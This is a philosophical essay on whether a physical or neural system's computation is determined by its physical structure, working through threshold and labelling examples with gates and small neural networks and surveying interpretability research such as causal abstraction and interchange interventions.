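| x₁ | x₂ | Output | On if above 1.5 | On if above 0.5 | On only if exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last three columns are AND, OR and XOR. XOR is available here because the input types are fixed and we group only the output.

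Shagrir extends the example from gates to brains with a neuron whose signal ranges from 0 to 10 millivolts and is divided at either 5 or 2.5, though he says firing rates would be more realistic. He thinks complex systems are more likely to allow several groupings because they have more units to group. This is doubtful, since more units also mean more rows of the input-output table that a grouping has to fit, and a grouping can easily fail when activations vary smoothly.

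Suppose each input to the adding neuron can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and counts as on if it is above 0.5. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.6 are both on and add up to 1.2, while inputs of 0.9 and 0.4 add up to 1.3 with only one on, so no output threshold gives AND. No output threshold gives OR either, because 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8 with neither input on, while 0.6 and 0 add up to 0.6 with one on. With this input threshold, the neuron is ambiguous between AND and OR only if its inputs cluster near particular values.

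Some groupings are also finer than others. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is the product of its two input voltages, which stay within the bands 0–0.2, 0.4–0.5 and 0.8–0.9 volts. If everything above 0.5 volts counts as 1, the device computes AND. A finer grouping makes it a multiplier. When we chain such devices, the multiplication still holds but the AND doesn't. Two inputs of 0.8 volts give 0.64, which counts as 1, but two inputs of 0.64 give about 0.41, which counts as 0.

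### Do later neurons settle the cut?

A natural objection is that the network itself determines how activations are grouped. An activation affects the output only through later neurons, whose weights and biases make them respond to some differences between activations and not to others. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker defends a principle of this kind, on which all voltages up to 5 volts are a single digit if the system's outputs don't depend on differences among them.

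Suppose the adding neuron sends its sum only to a threshold neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1.5, which outputs 1 when the sum is 2 and 0 when the sum is 0 or 1. Nothing later in the network can respond to the difference between 0 and 1, so the cut is at 1.5. With a bias of −0.5, it would be at 0.5. In general, two values of an activation belong to the same type if replacing one with the other never changes the network's output, whatever the other neurons are doing. This rule doesn't depend on what anything represents. Egan makes a similar point about a gate in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, arguing that the gate's response to different voltages is a causal fact and that no semantic facts are needed.

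This rule does fix groupings inside a network, but it often gives more than two groups. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1 turns sums of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0 and 1, so it merges the lowest two. With a bias of −0.5, it turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1.5 and merges nothing. In general, a ReLU neuron with a positive weight merges all the values too low to turn it on and gives a different output for each higher value. If the sum goes to two threshold neurons, one with a bias of −1.5 and one with −0.5, the network's behavior may differ for all three sums. If it does, the rule gives three groups, and the adding neuron computes neither AND nor OR.

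Gualtiero Piccinini and Tucker also disagree about whether the whole system determines which states of a part count as separate digits. Piccinini, who developed a mechanistic account of computation, assumes that a state is a separate digit for a part only if it is one for the whole. Tucker rejects this because a part can respond differently to three voltage ranges while the device containing it responds to only two. He concludes that the part may compute with more digits than the whole. If the adding neuron feeds a single threshold neuron with a bias of −1.5, Piccinini's assumption favours AND, while Tucker's view favours a three-valued sum. The two views differ on the function even though neither appeals to content.

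The final output has no later neurons. According to Fresco's *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (2021), Shagrir accepts that an arm can settle what an ordinary two-range gate computes, if the arm moves only when both inputs are high. In Shagrir's harder case, a three-range gate like gate A is connected to an arm with three levels of movement, which Fresco illustrates as up to 45 degrees, 45 to 90 degrees, and more than 90. The gate computes OR if medium and high movement both count as moving, and AND if only high movement does. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) points out that the number of possible movements can be increased beyond three, in response to the possible objection that the three levels make the gate three-valued.

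According to Shagrir, the inputs don't settle which function is computed either. If we replaced the mechanism that turns light into neural signals with another that delivered the same information, the visual system would still perform the same computation. Light usually varies smoothly, so it is compatible with either threshold. Where the inputs come in steps, Shagrir applies his argument to the larger system that includes the sensors. But this requires two workable groupings of the larger system, and he doesn't show that there are always two.

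A trained network often has no threshold of its own, and the software that uses it supplies one. Suppose a network scores medical scans from 0 to 1. One clinic flags scans that score above 0.5, and another flags those above 0.2. The clinics use the same weights but get different functions from scans to flags. With a language model, there may be no threshold. When the software picks the next piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities, even a small difference in a score changes how likely each piece is.

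Fresco and colleagues also worry that if we rely on a circuit's surroundings, those may be indeterminate too. We might then be able to say only that the circuit computes one function relative to its surroundings computing another. This seems less serious for cuts than for labels. To establish that a later neuron treats sums of 0 and 1 alike, we need to know only that its output is the same for both, not what that output stands for. The worry still applies when the later activations are graded, because someone then has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

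### Is the finer function the real one?

Another reply is that gate A computes the three-valued function in the nine-row table, not AND or OR, and that we can derive both Boolean functions from it. Dewhurst takes this view, arguing that a system with three digits only appears to have two when we decide to merge some of them. The corresponding claim about the adding neuron is that it really computes x₁ + x₂.

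Shagrir tries to block this reply with a variant in which one structure lies in the gates' electrical charges and another in their temperature. He says there may then be no deeper function that covers both, but there always is one. If two groupings of the states each give a consistent table, we can sort the states by both at once, pairing each charge with a temperature. The pairing is contrived, but the combined table is consistent because the input types under each grouping fix the output type under that grouping.

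His other answer is stronger. Suppose you and I each use a device to add, and yours distinguishes three voltage ranges while mine distinguishes two. We would normally say that they perform the same computation. Shagrir makes the same point about two people whose visual systems work out depth from the differences between the images in their two eyes. If one of Mary's neurons has a third stable range and Paul's doesn't, a theory of vision will still describe them the same way. Otherwise it might not be able to generalise over people at all. Dewhurst accepts that the two adders perform different computations on his view, but he thinks we should say that they share an algorithm.

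That is a serious drawback for neural networks. Engineers often round a network's weights to save memory, which changes its outputs slightly, so strictly speaking the rounded network computes a different function. It is also unclear where the refinement should stop. Fresco and colleagues note that one system can have several input-output tables at different levels of detail, such as macroscopic, microscopic and quantum. Tucker's principle gives a stopping point if the system's outputs come in steps, but not if they vary smoothly. Shagrir holds that the task determines the level of detail, and he appeals to content here.

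### Neurons, brain regions and plasticity

Fresco and colleagues think that which function a single neuron or a whole brain region computes can be indeterminate too. One objection is that brains are too noisy and continuous for examples about gates to apply. They reply that a neuron's spikes are all-or-none, so we can still treat neurons as units that either fire or don't. This works for single spikes, but many descriptions of the brain use firing rates, which are graded, so we again have to decide where to set the thresholds.

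They also argue that noise can add to the indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett pointed out that the physical facts don't determine whether a change in temperature or a sudden acceleration is an input to a machine or interference. The designer of an artefact can decide, but a brain has no designer, so even the number of its inputs may be undetermined.

For neuroscience, Fresco and colleagues draw the lesson that finding a function that fits a structure isn't enough. A scientist also needs a reason to prefer it to the other functions that fit, and can look for one in the structures that feed into the circuit and receive its output. Their model is the work of Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues, who have spent more than 20 years on the LGMD, the locust's collision-detecting neuron. In that neuron, the branches that receive signals about the speed of an approaching object compress them logarithmically.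 The cell adds this to a contribution h that depends on the object's size, and the region where spikes begin approximately exponentiates the sum. If v is the speed signal, the result is

e^(log v + h) = v · e^h

The neuron as a whole multiplies v by a factor that depends on size. Fresco and colleagues hold that the surrounding structures "tap off" multiplication but leave the function of the zone where the signals merge indeterminate. They also hold that different surrounding structures might tap off addition for another visual task.

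Fresco and colleagues conjecture, without offering experimental evidence, that this happens throughout the brain. A single structure could serve several purposes, perceptual, emotional or regulatory, because different surroundings use different computations that it performs. These surroundings might be active in turn or all at once. This would help to explain neural plasticity, the brain's ability to put existing structures to new uses when resources are limited.

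The adding neuron shows that such an arrangement is possible and takes few neurons. If its output goes to two threshold neurons with biases of −1.5 and −0.5, the network computes AND and OR simultaneously from the same sum. But we can describe this without any indeterminacy, as one neuron computing a sum and two others comparing it with different thresholds. Evidence that the brain reuses its circuits in this way would support the conjecture about plasticity, but it wouldn't show that the shared circuit's function is indeterminate.

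## How many descriptions fit a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from a trained network's weights and activations which algorithm it uses. They have to group and label activations just as we grouped and labelled voltages, and in a small enough network a computer can try every way of doing so. Most of these experiments hold the network's overall function fixed and count the algorithms that fit it, so they provide only indirect evidence about the choice between AND and OR.

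### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. The network has two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 parts that still gave the right answer on all the test data, and called these perfect circuits.

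They then looked for the logic gates that each perfect circuit could consist of. An interpretation gives every neuron a cut between two ranges of activation, one read as 0 and the other as 1, and a gate. It counts only if the mapping from activations to values is consistent, which means that for each neuron j

τⱼ(Nⱼ(h)) = gⱼ(τ(h))

Here h stands for the activations that feed into the neuron, Nⱼ is the arithmetic the network performs on them, gⱼ is the proposed gate, and τ maps activations to 0s and 1s. Applying Nⱼ to h and then τ to the result must give the same value as applying τ to h and then gⱼ to the result. The perfect circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

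Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network in more detail, and it helps explain why so many descriptions fit. In one of its circuits, a neuron in the first middle layer computes NAND if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and NOR if only those above 0.321 do.

| Inputs that are on | Activation | Cut at −0.003 | Cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| one | between the two cuts | 1 | 0 |
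| both | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

This is an inverted version of the earlier adding neuron. A second neuron in the same layer can be interpreted in the same two ways, with cuts at 0.230 and 0.693. The circuit has 24 consistent interpretations. In 12 of them the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR, and in the other 12 the functions are swapped. Either arrangement can produce XOR, which is 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. The whole network computes XOR in all 24 interpretations, so only its algorithm is undetermined, but for each of these two neurons the function itself is undetermined.

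Some of this variety comes from allowing only two values per neuron when these neurons have three distinguishable levels. Méloux and colleagues' definition of a mapping permits a third value, but their search covers only binary gates.

These counts also exclude interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, because the higher range is always labelled 1. Without that convention, the counts would be much larger. The circuit with 24 interpretations has four neurons between its inputs and its output, and swapping the labels of each one independently would give 16 versions of every interpretation, or 384 in all.

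The number of interpretations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues varied the middle layers from two neurons to five and trained on several gates, the median rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that use most of the network. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the count, perhaps because each gate then has fewer neurons to itself, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had several interpretations, so training isn't the source of the problem.

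A larger test used a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three, trained to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. A search of the last few layers found 3,209 circuits that reproduce those layers' behaviour. Combining any of these with the complete earlier layers gives a circuit that reproduces the behaviour of the whole network, so the network has at least 3,209 such circuits. This is weaker evidence than the XOR results because it counts circuits, not interpretations, and the part searched is about as small as the XOR network.

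### Copying activations from one run to another

Consistency only concerns what happens when a network runs normally. A stricter test is to interfere with the network and see whether it responds as the proposed algorithm would. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that illustrates this test.

Its task is to compare two pairs of items and decide whether they match in one respect: both pairs contain two items that are the same, or both contain two that are different. One algorithm for this uses three XNOR gates. B₁ compares the first pair, B₂ compares the second, and C compares B₁ with B₂. The network takes four inputs, and its first layer computes

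H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is positive. Let a be H₁ + H₂, the size of the difference within the first pair, and let b be the same for the second pair. The next layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron combines these with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 (the example needs the minus signs), which gives

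y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We match the network to the algorithm by reading B₁ as 1 when H₁ equals H₂, B₂ as 1 when H₃ equals H₄, and C as 1 when y is zero or less.

When the network runs on the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair is the same and the second is different, so C is 0. In a separate run on 1, 0, 0, 0, H₁ is 1 and H₂ is 0. If we copy those two activations into the first run, a becomes 1, b is still 1, and y falls to 0, so C becomes 1. The algorithm gives the same output, because changing B₁ from 1 to 0 while B₂ is 0 makes C equal to 1. Copying activations between runs like this is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is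 the share of these interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Méloux and colleagues used an interchange test on two candidate algorithms in their first XOR network. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 ways to place their variables in the network and get a perfect score. But the test can be much stricter than a check for consistency. The second network had 114,230 consistent interpretations across its circuits, while only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange test, in a total of 12 placements.

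Two of those four formulas, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or (neither A nor B))", are the same formula with two neurons relabelled. One neuron stands for "A or B" in the first and "neither A nor B" in the second. The other stands for "not (A and B)" in the first and "A and B" in the second. The label ambiguity therefore remains, despite the attempt to exclude it.

No interchange test can remove this ambiguity, because the test copies activations and compares outputs, and neither step depends on what we call the activations. If we relabel a variable and adjust the gates on either side of it, the new algorithm passes or fails exactly as the old one did. For the same reason, the test can't determine whether the network from the earlier example multiplies modulo 5 or adds modulo 4.

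### Alignment maps without limits

In the XNOR network each variable has its own pair of neurons, but training rarely produces this arrangement. Suppose a network stores p + q in one neuron and p − q in another. Then p is half the sum of the two activations, and neither neuron holds it alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation in two steps. First, a translation redescribes the activations with a reversible function, such as a rotation of the axes. Then a grouping matches the new variables with those of the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if interventions have the same effects in both. They report that earlier work found the three-gate algorithm in a trained network only after a rotation.

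Whether an algorithm fits a network depends on which alignment maps we allow. An alignment map is a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under five assumptions, that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

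- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

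The theorem shows that a network's function and its responses to interchange interventions together don't determine its algorithm unless we restrict the maps. It doesn't show that a network computes every function, because the maps can't change the network's inputs or outputs. Sutter and colleagues take the inputs as they are and treat the highest-scoring output as the answer.

The proof relies on every layer retaining complete information about the input. The map can encode the entire input in each of its new variables, so we can calculate any variable of the algorithm from its own code. An interchange intervention then mixes codes from different inputs, which never happens in a normal run. The inverse map must turn this mixture back into activations, and we can define it so that those activations produce the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough activations to choose from,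 because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many settings of the activations that produce each answer.

In this construction, the map computes the answer and the network only passes it on. The fake primality tester worked the same way, except that its computation was hidden in the encoding of the inputs. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as related to Putnam's and Searle's arguments but stronger, because it holds even if we require the right responses to interventions.

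### How hard the maps are to learn

A theorem about arbitrary functions might not matter if nobody could find the maps, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They used three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear transformation similar to a rotation, and a reversible neural network. The first task was to compare two pairs of items, where each item was a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers of a trained network but fitted the third much less well. With the reversible network, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

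They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task that requires completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The reversible network aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption and the proof doesn't cover them.

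Another experiment, by Sutter and colleagues, had a known right answer. They trained networks to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each stand for whether two items match. This is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but an algorithm can compute different intermediate values for each version. They trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first version and another to hold those of the second. With linear maps, the version each network had learned scored perfectly, while the other version scored only about 75% and 65%. With the reversible network, the difference almost disappeared.

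Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions "strikingly difficult" to identify and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of one algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Its score stayed around 50%, which is what guessing would give. A reversible network could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it didn't get above 55%, even on the training examples. Sutter and colleagues think the network was too small to learn such a complicated map.

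For most of the other algorithms, the maps reached near-perfect scores, though they were sometimes hard to learn. In one run on a small Pythia model, training made no progress for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly succeeded. When the experiment was repeated on five versions of the largest model, no good map was found for one version that had learned the task. Unrestricted maps are therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, even if training doesn't find a good map for every algorithm the theorem covers.

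### Does generalization pick out the algorithm?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They want a minimal notion of implementation, under which a network may implement every algorithm for its task. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does.

They illustrate this with another circuit for comparing pairs. Gate D₁ compares the first pair, and gate D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. Even so, we can recover the three-gate algorithm by defining B₂ as XNOR of D₁ and D₂, which always equals the result of comparing the second pair. However, interventions become strange. To set B₁ to 0, we have to change the value on a wire and also replace D₂'s rule with one that gives 1 when x₃ and x₄ differ.

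Most people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the three-gate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute that reaction to our expectation that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child uses the three-gate method to compare shapes and faces, we expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. We can't make such a prediction from a map that fits only the cases used to find it.

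One of Sutter and colleagues' results supports this. They tested their maps on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data. The reversible network still aligned the algorithm perfectly with the fully trained model, and a linear map did reasonably well, but the reversible network no longer aligned the algorithm with the randomly initialised model. Generalization therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't. They say more broadly in their discussion that the map fails to generalize, but the failure occurred only with the random model.

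It is less clear whether generalization can show which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with P, Q and R, Sutter and colleagues measured scores on fresh examples, and both algorithms still fit when they used the reversible network. A harder test with new kinds of items might separate the algorithms, but Sutter and colleagues didn't run the unseen-names test with a rival algorithm. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task. That seems sensible, but it means they have no general rule for deciding which algorithm a network uses.

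### What the inputs and outputs are about

How the network generalizes doesn't determine the labels either. Suppose we swap the labels 0 and 1 at each of B₁, B₂ and C in the XNOR network. All three gates become XOR gates, and an output of 1 now means that the two pairs don't match in the relevant respect. Both descriptions predict the same value of y for every new input, so no amount of new data could support one over the other.

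Geiger and colleagues don't try to settle this, because they assume that the inputs and outputs are "already associated with semantic content". In their example, two inputs stand for shapes, two stand for facial expressions, and the output stands for yes or no. They explain how the states between input and output get their content. A state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent it. One such state, B₂, represents that two faces have the same expression because it compares inputs that represent expressions and affects an output that represents the answer.

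This account of the middle of a network is plausible, but it can't help decide whether content is needed to fix a function. Someone who holds the semantic view will say that the account starts from a function already fixed by the contents of the inputs and outputs. An opponent will say that assigning 0 and 1 to the inputs and outputs would have been enough, without mentioning faces.

Misrepresentation creates a further difficulty. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair of different items, which it treats as the same. Strictly speaking, it implements an algorithm that includes this exception, so it makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues note that we can say it misrepresents the pair only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits the network less accurately. They suggest we might prefer the simpler one because it may predict more, or because the larger system may treat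 the exception as an error and tend to correct it. Either way, the network's actual behaviour doesn't determine which function it is supposed to compute.

### New tasks for the same weights

In model reprogramming, engineers make a trained network perform a new task by changing only how they encode its inputs and read its outputs. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein took image classifiers trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories and made them count squares. They put a small picture of some squares in the middle of a larger image filled with a pattern of coloured pixels. They found the pattern with the ordinary training procedure, but adjusted the pixels instead of the weights. They read the category "tench" as one square, "goldfish" as two, and so on up to ten. The same method made the classifiers recognise handwritten digits.

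Any computation that depends on the number of squares has to happen inside the network, because the encoder pastes every picture into the same pattern and the list of output labels is fixed. Training put information about the task into that pattern, but a fixed pattern can't contain the answer for a particular picture. The method worked much less well on networks with random weights, which suggests that it relies on what the classifier has learned.

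Later methods give the encoder more to do. In 2024 Chengyi Cai and colleagues used a small neural network to adapt the pattern to each image. This can improve accuracy, but the encoder may then do some of the work. One way to check is to train the encoder with a much simpler network in place of the large one and see how much of the accuracy remains.

Reprogramming, unlike relabelling, changes what physically happens, just as loading a different program into a universal computer does. Consider a threshold neuron with three inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, which computes the majority function. If we hold the third input at 0, the neuron's sum is x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and it computes AND. If we hold it at 1, the sum is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and it computes OR. The weights are the same in both cases, but when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The third input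 accounts for this difference without any appeal to semantic content.

The reprogrammed classifier does involve some relabelling, though. When it receives the frame with one square inside, its "tench" unit has the highest score. We can describe this run as a correct count of one or as a photograph classifier mistaking a patterned image for a fish. Whether the answer is right depends only on which output labels we choose.

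### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If so many algorithms fit one network, it might be easier to test whether two networks use the same algorithm than to identify that algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

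The test starts by making variants of each network. It changes components that don't contribute to the behaviour in question, so each variant should still use the same algorithm. It then measures how closely a linear transformation can match the activations of two networks. If a network is regularly closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably use different algorithms. Each round makes one such comparison for each network and scores a point whenever the variant is at least as close. With s points after n rounds, the result, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

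1 − |s/n − 1|

If the variants always win, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If they win half the time, as they should when nothing distinguishes the networks, s is n and congruity is 1.

They tried the test on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six versions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same version, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For language models completing a sentence with the right name, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

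These results show that two networks can differ in ways that matter even when we can't name a unique algorithm for either. But we have to specify beforehand which components the test should ignore as irrelevant, and the test compares activations only by linear transformations, so it depends on the kind of restriction that Sutter and colleagues say we lack a principled way to choose. It also can't detect a difference in labels, so it would classify the network that multiplies modulo 5 and its twin that adds modulo 4 as using the same algorithm.

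## Shagrir's and Sprevak's arguments that content selects the computation

Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak both think that when several functions fit one system, what its states represent helps determine which function it computes. Shagrir bases his argument on the different ways a system's states can be grouped, using gates whose function changes with the threshold between groups. Sprevak focuses on how the states are labelled, and his example is a gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage stands for 1.

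### Shagrir's four steps

Shagrir set out his four-step argument at length in 2001. It concerns what he calls syntactic structures, patterns of types such as "an AND gate beside an XOR gate". His pair of three-range gates has that structure if we divide the voltages at 5 volts, and the structure of two OR gates if we divide them at 2.5 volts.

1. A cognitive system may implement several syntactic structures at once.
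2. A computational theory of the system counts only the structure that underlies the task in question.
3. So something besides the implemented structures must help determine which computation the system performs.
4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

The three-range gates show that the same hardware can implement several structures. Shagrir offers no measured example from a brain, and argues only that nothing about being cognitive would prevent this. Small trained networks do provide real examples. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues examined, one neuron computes NAND or NOR depending on where the line between low and high values is drawn. But the premise is only that a system *may* implement several structures. An ordinary gate with two well-separated voltage bands has one sensible grouping, so content isn't needed to select one.

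### Visex and audex

The claim that a theory counts only one structure needs more defence. Shagrir's main illustration comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1991 imagined two physically identical parts of different nervous systems. One, called visex, belongs to a visual system and computes depth from differences between the two eyes' images. The other, audex, belongs to the auditory system of remote creatures and computes a property of sounds. If a surgeon moved an audex into a visex's place, it would start to compute depth.

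Davies concluded that visex and audex perform different computations because their states represent different things. Egan disagrees in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, where she holds that computational states don't have their contents essentially. On her view, visex and audex perform the same computation if the same mathematical description fits both, whether their states represent depth or sound.

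Shagrir thinks Egan is right about the case as she and Davies describe it, but he points out that they both assume voltages are grouped the same way in visex and in audex, its physical duplicate in the auditory system. Suppose instead that a receptor in visex signals one kind of light intensity at 0–5 millivolts and another at 5–10, while the same receptor in audex signals one kind of sound intensity at 0–2.5 millivolts and another at 2.5–10. Gates that work as AND gates in visex might then work as OR gates in audex. The two physically identical parts would compute different functions, and the difference would have to come from outside them.

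Dewhurst replies with a dilemma. If the two parts differ physically, it is trivial that their computations differ. If they don't, the case is the same as the three-range gate, and he would describe both parts by their three ranges. He is right that the example contains no new kind of ambiguity, but it is meant to show how a change of surroundings could resolve the existing one. Shagrir concedes in a footnote that visex and audex both sit among other components of a nervous system, which complicates the example. The neurons that receive visex's output might respond only to whether it is above 5 millivolts, and the neurons that receive audex's output only to whether it is above 2.5 millivolts. The wiring would then explain why the two parts compute different functions, without any mention of light or sound.

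### Why not count every structure?

Someone could accept everything so far and say that a system's computational identity is the whole set of structures it implements, and that vision scientists mention only one because only one interests them. Shagrir replies, among other things, that a system's task doesn't depend on the observer, since visex extracts depth and doesn't digest food, whatever anyone wants to explain. He also returns to Mary and Paul, arguing that a theory that counted the whole set couldn't describe their visual systems in the same way.

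His third reply compares vision science to physics. A physicist may treat a piece of wood and a piece of metal as equivalent because they have the same temperature, despite their many other differences. He says a vision scientist likewise treats Mary's and Paul's visual systems as equivalent because the same structure underlies their vision.

This analogy seems to support the opposing view. The wood and the metal each have a temperature, a mass and a colour, and nothing has to select temperature as *the* physical property of either. If Mary's and Paul's visual systems both implement a certain structure, we can say they share it and ignore any others that Mary's implements. Each system would compute everything it implements, so content would not be needed to select the computation.

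Shagrir answers this objection in his 2022 book. He argues that if we classify objects by temperature, we have to group the wood and the metal together when their temperatures match. But when we classify devices by what they compute, we may count a device as a pair of OR gates even though it also implements the adder, so implementing the adder is not enough to make something an adder.

But the objector denies this. A stone is hot regardless of what anyone does with it, but it is a paperweight only if someone uses it to hold down paper. If "computes addition" works like "is hot", Shagrir's device adds even while someone is using it for something else. If it works like "is a paperweight", Shagrir is right that we need a further fact. He points out that scientists explain a device's ability to add by citing its AND and XOR gates and leaving out whatever else it implements. That is true, but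 it doesn't favour either reading, because we also explain a burn by citing the metal's temperature and leaving out its colour, even though the metal has both.

Shagrir also argues that his opponents can't avoid choosing. Counting only a system's finest structure brings back the problem of the two adders. If coarser structures count too, a scientist can pick the one relevant to the task, which is what he claimed. But picking which of several computations to cite in an explanation is different from determining which of them the system performs.

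### Ruling out everything except content

If something has to select a single structure, Shagrir argues that content does. He starts with how we describe computations. We say that a system computes 34 + 56, the next move of the white queen, or the shape of an object, and all of these descriptions mention what the states represent. This is suggestive at best, since Egan would call the queen and the object part of the gloss.

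His main argument is by elimination. The system's internal physical properties can't select among the structures, because the same properties implement all of them. He also excludes the sensors and other mechanisms that connect the system to the world, since replacing them needn't change the computation. He says the remaining candidates are the environmental features and conscious experiences that correlate with neural states. Because we associate these with content, he concludes that content selects the structure.

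He answers the suggestion that a screen would settle what a device computes by citing the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. A device might use one structure to produce the drawing as a duck and another to produce it as a rabbit, so we couldn't tell from the screen which computation it performs. The example is hard to assess because the same physical process produces the same picture in both cases. Someone who doubts that the task makes a computational difference will doubt it here too.

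The larger difficulty is that content differs from correlation with the environment, because representations can be wrong. A neuron might be highly active when either an orange or a badly lit apple is in view. Its high activity would correlate with "oranges or badly lit apples", but on most theories of content it would represent oranges, and so misrepresent the apples as oranges.

Shagrir says that his argument works with any familiar theory of content, but in his examples he takes the content of a neural state to be whatever it correlates with. On that theory, the facts left over after the elimination are facts about content. On a theory that allows for mistakes, the leftover facts include correlations that aren't content, and the elimination gives no reason to think that content, rather than these correlations, selects the structure. Shagrir also deals only briefly with the main rival to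 content, which is how other parts of the system use a signal.

Shagrir finds further support in David Marr's theory of vision. To work out depth, a visual system has to match points in one eye's image with points in the other's, and many matches are possible. Marr narrowed them down using facts about the world, such as that objects have mostly smooth surfaces, so depth usually changes gradually. Egan holds that such facts help scientists discover the computation but aren't part of what makes it the computation it is. Shagrir replies that a neural mechanism implements many algorithms, so facts about the world are needed to pick one out.

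Evidence doesn't usually make a conclusion true, so content can help identify a computation without determining which computation it is. Shagrir's reading works only if the visual system really implements several suitable algorithms, with no further hidden fact for content to reveal. He shows only that this is possible.

### From colours to shapes

Shagrir accepts that we can change what a calculator's digits represent, for example from numbers to apples and oranges, without changing its computation. This is a common objection to the semantic view, but he thinks only formal features of content matter, and the most basic of these is which represented objects fall into the same class. The following cases, adapted from his examples, involve a neuron whose signal we could divide at either 2.5 or 5 millivolts.

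| What the signal represents | 0–2.5 mV | 2.5–5 mV | 5–10 mV | Where to cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | green | green | red | 5 mV |
| Shapes | round | round | rectangular | 5 mV |
| Colours, with the middle range changed | green | red | red | 2.5 mV |

Changing the contents from colours to shapes leaves the cut between voltage ranges where it was, so the computation stays the same. Changing only the middle range's content from green to red moves the cut and may turn an AND gate into an OR gate. A different cut doesn't always change the computation, since two systems whose neurons switch at different voltages can still implement the same structure.

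This puts Shagrir between Egan and the philosopher Tyler Burge, who argued in 1986 that the contents of visual states are part of their computational identity. Burge imagined a world with different physical conditions in which the same processes in the eyes and brain would represent different things, and he concluded that the computation would differ too. Like Egan, Shagrir holds that the computation would stay the same, but he makes an exception if the new world also changes the grouping.

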